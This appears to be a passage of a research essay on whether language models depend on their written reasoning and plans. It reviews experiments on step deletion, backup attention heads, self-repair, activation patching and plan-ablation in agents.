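A model may need to reason without needing every part of its reasoning, most simply because some parts repeat others. If a model calculates a quantity and later checks it by another method, it may need one of the two calculations, but either would do. Other parts may explore possibilities that the model then abandons.

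Basu and Chakraborty found this pattern in DeepSeek-V3.2. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K by 55 percentage points, but deleting a single sentence changed only 3.6% of its answers. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that four ways of altering or removing a single step had very similar outcomes. It attributes this to redundancy, meaning that models could recover the answer from other steps.

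Information can also affect the answer without passing through the necessary reasoning. In an example from Bürger and colleagues, a model has to write out a conversion of laboratory values into familiar units before it can make a diagnosis. It might then take the patient's age into account in a single internal step, without writing anything about age. In that case, the written reasoning is necessary for the diagnosis but not for the influence of age.

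They tested for this separate route using two details in thyroid patients' records. They started with reasoning that Qwen3-8B had written without the detail and found the earliest point after which the model's forced answer no longer changed. Then they added the detail to the prompt, kept the reasoning and its internal state fixed, and measured how much the forced answer changed. This change, called a direct effect in mediation analysis, was about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and about 14% for a field called "query on thyroxine".

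Most of the influence of these two details therefore seems to depend on a change in the reasoning, even though the details could in principle have affected the answer directly. The percentages are approximate, because the direct effect comes from forced answers and the total effect from ordinary ones. They could also be too low, because the model has already settled on an answer by the chosen point and a new detail may have little chance of changing it.

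### Harder problems

Zhao and colleagues found that step scores on AIME had much the same distribution as those on easier mathematics problems, and they take this as evidence against the view that harder problems make reasoning more faithful. If models need written reasoning more on harder problems, one might expect fewer low-scoring steps on AIME.

Jia and Mu (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of the solution, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer was then wrong, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets. MMLU tests academic knowledge, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

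| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

In all three models, altered steps caused more errors on the datasets where accuracy was lower. Jia and Mu describe the DeepSeek model as an exception because altered steps caused fewer errors on MMLU than on GSM8K, but it was also more accurate on MMLU, so it fits the pattern by their own measure of difficulty. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since the DeepSeek model was the least accurate on two of the three datasets but made far fewer errors from altered steps than Llama did. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its work.

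Different datasets also received different kinds of alteration, so it is cleaner to compare number changes alone. For Gemma, these led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Inserting misleading statements into the harder problems led to wrong answers in only 18.6% of cases. A hard task therefore isn't enough to reveal a model's dependence on its text if the alteration misses the part the model relies on.

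The rates for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high, because human annotators judged that some answers marked wrong were right. In a random sample they checked, the rate for Gemma was 24%, compared with 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same.

Low scores can arise in two ways, which makes the two studies easier to reconcile. On an easy problem, a model may give the right answer whatever the step contains. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that 24% of responses had a high chance of success from the first step with a model's thinking mode off, and 61% with it on. Later steps in such responses have little to add. On a hard problem, a forced answer may be wrong regardless of the step, because much of the work remains. Both situations produce scores near zero, so similar distributions needn't mean that the model relies on its reasoning to a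 similar degree.

The effect of the altered step's position fits this explanation. Scores from forced answers tend to rise towards the end of the reasoning, but when Jia and Mu let models continue, early alterations caused errors in 33.5% of cases and late ones in 22.5%. This is partly because an early mistake has more steps left in which to spread.

Longer reasoning will also tend to contain a larger share of dispensable steps. In Yu and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 7 steps on GSM8K and 158 on AIME. If a 158-step solution depended completely on ten of its steps, the other 94% could still score near zero.

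## Evidence from inside the model

When the plan and the executor's own search both point to the billing configuration, the edit looks the same whichever led to it. The model's internal activity may still differ between the two cases. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates the *hidden state*, a long list of numbers for each position in the text. Attention heads, small components within the layers, copy information from one position to another. An experimenter can *ablate* a component, replacing its output with zeros, an average or its output on other text, and see whether the answer changes.

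Ablating one component at a time has the same weakness as deleting a plan. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two neurons that both activate a third. Either one brings the third close to its maximum, so ablating just one barely changes anything, and an experimenter who tests them separately will miss both. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Mueller recommends activating components as well as ablating them, and counting a component as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour.

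In 2024, Mueller knew of no components in a large language model that were fully redundant in this way. Components more often add to one another's effects, so each makes a measurable contribution. But two earlier studies had found what Mueller considers preemption between components.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence and so raise its score as the next word. Ablating all three reduced the gap between the two names' scores by only 5%, because other heads, some of them called "backup name movers", made up for the loss.

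Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the handover in more detail in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In their version of the experiment, the gap fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole attention layers in Chinchilla 7B. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating layer 18 removed its support for the right answer, and layer 20 then raised that answer's score more than it did without the ablation. When they ablated middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.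 Researchers had earlier suggested that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

Mueller argues that ordinary ablation finds the main component in such cases and misses only the backup. That is true here because the backup compensated only partially. If it had fully restored the answer, ablating the main component would not have changed the answer either, and the experimenter would have missed both components.

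Gong and colleagues also ablated the name movers while holding the backups at their values from the intact run, which is the internal equivalent of blocking an executor's fallback. The gap fell by 0.85, about three times the 0.28 drop from the simple ablation. This is good evidence that the name movers contributed more in the intact run than the simple ablation showed.

### Backups that were never idle

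Some compensation involves no backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which one component raises a word's score and a later component responds by lowering it 70% as much. If the first adds 10 points and the second takes away 7, ablating the first removes both effects, so the score falls by only 3 even though the second component never supported the word. In mediation analysis terms, the first component's negative mediated effect partly cancelled its positive direct effect.

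Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model accounted for just over half of the verdict. They then changed this signal in steps from its normal value to its value for the opposite verdict, rather than deleting it. They reasoned that the output of an idle backup should stay constant until the signal becomes weak and only then change, whereas the output of a component that always responds to the signal should change linearly with it.

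Of the 81 downstream units tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and their responses were roughly linear. In 52 of the 68, the unit's support for the verdict grew as the signal weakened. The featured unit in each model opposed the correct verdict in the intact run, so it was not an inactive backup.

A straight line rules out a sudden switch but not preemption. If the main component suppresses a backup in proportion to its own activity, weakening the main component will release the backup gradually. The backup's contribution in the intact run is more informative, because it should be near zero for an idle backup and negative for one that opposes the answer. Gong and colleagues measured a combined contribution of +0.57 from GPT-2's eight backups in the intact run, so as a group they were neither idle nor opposed to the answer. Ahmad and colleagues' main results also come from a single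 task with a one-word answer.

Compensation may not be universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that four models used for a task about animacy and found almost no replacement. However, the search for a replacement appears to have ranked the remaining connections by their importance in the intact model, where a dormant backup would look unimportant.

### Damaging and restoring components

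An experimenter can damage a component in an intact run or restore one in a damaged run, which is usually a run on an altered prompt that no longer supports the original answer. Restoring a component means giving it the activity it had on the original prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows that the two methods find different structures. If the answer requires both components A and B, damaging A loses the answer, but restoring A alone doesn't recover it because B is still damaged. If either component is enough, damaging A doesn't change the answer because B still works, but restoring A recovers it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes combining the methods.

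These are the two measurements from mediation analysis. Damaging measures TE − NDE, and restoring measures the NIE. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives this formally, but uses "natural indirect effect" for the damaging measurement. In GPT-2 small, damaging one name mover lowered the gap between the names by 0.29, while restoring it raised the gap by 2.58. Heads that detect repeated names showed the opposite pattern. Damaging them hurt the model's performance, but restoring any one of them had almost no effect because each depends on the others.

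Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that the heads called "backups" are of at least two kinds. Three of the documented backups had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so they seem to contribute in parallel. Another, L10H2, behaved more like a real backup, and its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed.

Neither method detects a completely dormant backup, because damaging it changes nothing and its activity in the intact run contains nothing to restore. Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant part. They instead ablate the main components first, then look for others whose importance grows. Across 12 further tests, this growth usually agreed with a separate measure of repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

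### Replaying a run without its plan

Mehta and Datta used a model's hidden states to study written plans. In their household task, they asked the agent for its plan before its second action. They then prepared two histories with the same actions and observations, only one of which included the request and the plan. Before each later action, they gave the model both histories and compared the resulting hidden states. Their measure, cosine distance, is 0 when two states point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

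For Llama-3.1-70B, the average distance over 80 tasks fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068. Before the plan, the two histories were identical and the distance was practically zero.

The plan could govern the whole run even as its original text makes less and less difference, so the fall does not show that the model forgot the plan. After the first action, both histories contain the thought and action that the agent wrote with the plan in view. If the agent wrote "I'll take the mug from the cabinet so that I can heat it", the history without the plan now includes two of the plan's steps.

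A large distance is also hard to interpret, because the histories differ in length, word positions and conversational structure as well as in the plan's content. These other differences can offset the effect of the content, so the distance isn't an upper limit on that effect. Mehta and Datta propose comparisons with shuffled plans, paraphrases and filler of the same length.

Models that write out their reasoning pose another problem because they restate the plan as they go. Removing this reasoning from only one history made the hidden states differ even before the plan appeared, so both histories need the same treatment. In Qwen3-32B, which reasons this way, the distance between the hidden states grew to about 0.13 over the run instead of shrinking. This result comes from 15 tasks with longer runs, so the cause could be either the model or the run length.

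The researchers discarded the actions that the model proposed without the plan. Comparing them with the original actions would show whether the difference in hidden states affected what the agent did next. In a related test, the researchers added the measured difference to the agent's hidden states. Task success rose from 54.7% to 56.0%, well within chance variation.

They also tested how losing older messages affects an agent. Success was 56.7% with the full history, 22.0% when the agent kept only its instructions and four recent messages, and 20.7% when it kept the plan as well. The plan could still be useful, because the agent had also lost earlier observations, and a plan that works only in combination with them would produce the same result.

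### Rhymes that a model encodes but may not use

Several studies use "planning" differently, to mean an internal representation of a word that the model will write later. They are relevant because they separate whether information is present in a model from whether the model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave 14 models the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and had them write the second. The researchers looked for the coming rhyme in the hidden state at the line break, before the second line began.

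The first test used simple classifiers trained to predict the rhyme word from the hidden state. In the largest model of each of three families, the classifiers did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. But attention heads might simply have copied this information to the line break, with no later step using it.

To test whether the models used the hidden state at the line break, the researchers replaced it with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions switched to the new rhyme. The 95% interval is wide (48 to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Replacing the line break's hidden state at every layer changed the rhyme in 67% of completions for this model and at most 7% for the other 13. Most of those 13 models did switch rhymes when the researchers replaced the hidden state at the last word of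 the first line.

Ma and Rui acknowledge that the representation at Gemma's line break may influence the rhyme only when someone inserts it artificially. The layer-by-layer results make it more likely that the model also uses this representation ordinarily. From about layer 30, changing the last word largely stopped affecting the rhyme, and changing the line break started to affect it. If the later layers no longer depend on the last word, the information about the rhyme must reach them from somewhere else.

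The null results for the other models are weaker evidence. Changing the line break leaves the original rhyme available at the last word, so either position might be enough to produce it. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, changing the last word worked even in late layers, which shows that the last word takes priority when the two conflict. The line break could still be a backup. As a control, Ma and Rui replaced the last word's hidden state with zeros in Qwen3-32B, but they report only how often the *new* rhyme appeared. Measuring how often the original rhyme survived zeroing in late layers would show whether the line break can take over.

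Researchers traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads. Changing any one of these heads had no measurable effect, and changing the top three had almost none, but changing all five redirected 46% of completions. Testing heads one at a time would have missed them, as Mueller's argument predicts.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test for planning. The model must represent a later word in advance, and suppressing that representation must change the next word, change at least one word between that and the later word, and remove the later word from the output. When Gemma-2-2B wrote code to sort pairs by their second element, it represented the "1" that selects this element before writing it. Suppressing the representation made the model close the bracket early and produce code that failed. In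 a rhyming task, the same model selected its rhyme only at the end of the line.

This test would also miss redundant causes. If a second route restored the later word after the suppression, the test would classify the model as improvising. It also cannot decide cases where the later word already appears in the prompt, because the model may just be copying it. A supplied plan that names the file to edit always puts the later word in the prompt.

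### Telling a plan in use from an idle one

Information from a plan is *present* in a model if an experimenter can decode it from the hidden state, *usable* if inserting or changing it can alter the result, and *used* if it helped produce the result in the original run. A decoder will probably find the name of the billing configuration in any executor that has read the plan, even one that never acts on it. Steering experiments, such as those on individual reasoning steps, mainly show that information is usable.

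Transplanting activity from the original run can provide evidence of use. Suppose an experimenter records the activity on each route in a successful repair, then copies one route's activity into a run that has neither the plan nor a working search. An idle route has nothing useful to contribute. The three causal models of an executor make different predictions:

| Test | Double-route | Fallback | Idle plan |
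|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the plan route's activity into the failed run | success | success | failure |
| Copy the search route's activity into the failed run | success | failure | success |

Together, the two tests separate all three models, which success rates cannot do.

These tests require the experimenter to tell the two routes apart inside the model. Both routes may lead to the same internal representation of "billing configuration", so the experimenter would have to trace where that representation came from. Ma and Rui did something similar when they changed only the last word of a line, recorded how this altered the output of particular heads, and inserted just those outputs into an ordinary run. In a plan, the experimenter could change a file name. A partial change, like the steps that Ahmad and colleagues used, would be safer than a complete replacement, which might cause the model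 to detect a conflict and rely on its search instead.

A software repair also takes many model calls, and information passes between them outside the hidden state, in notes, commands and search results. A trace therefore has to follow this text as well as the activity inside each call. If the agent searched for "time zone" because the plan mentioned it, the search is part of the plan's causal path, even though the model got the file name from the search results.
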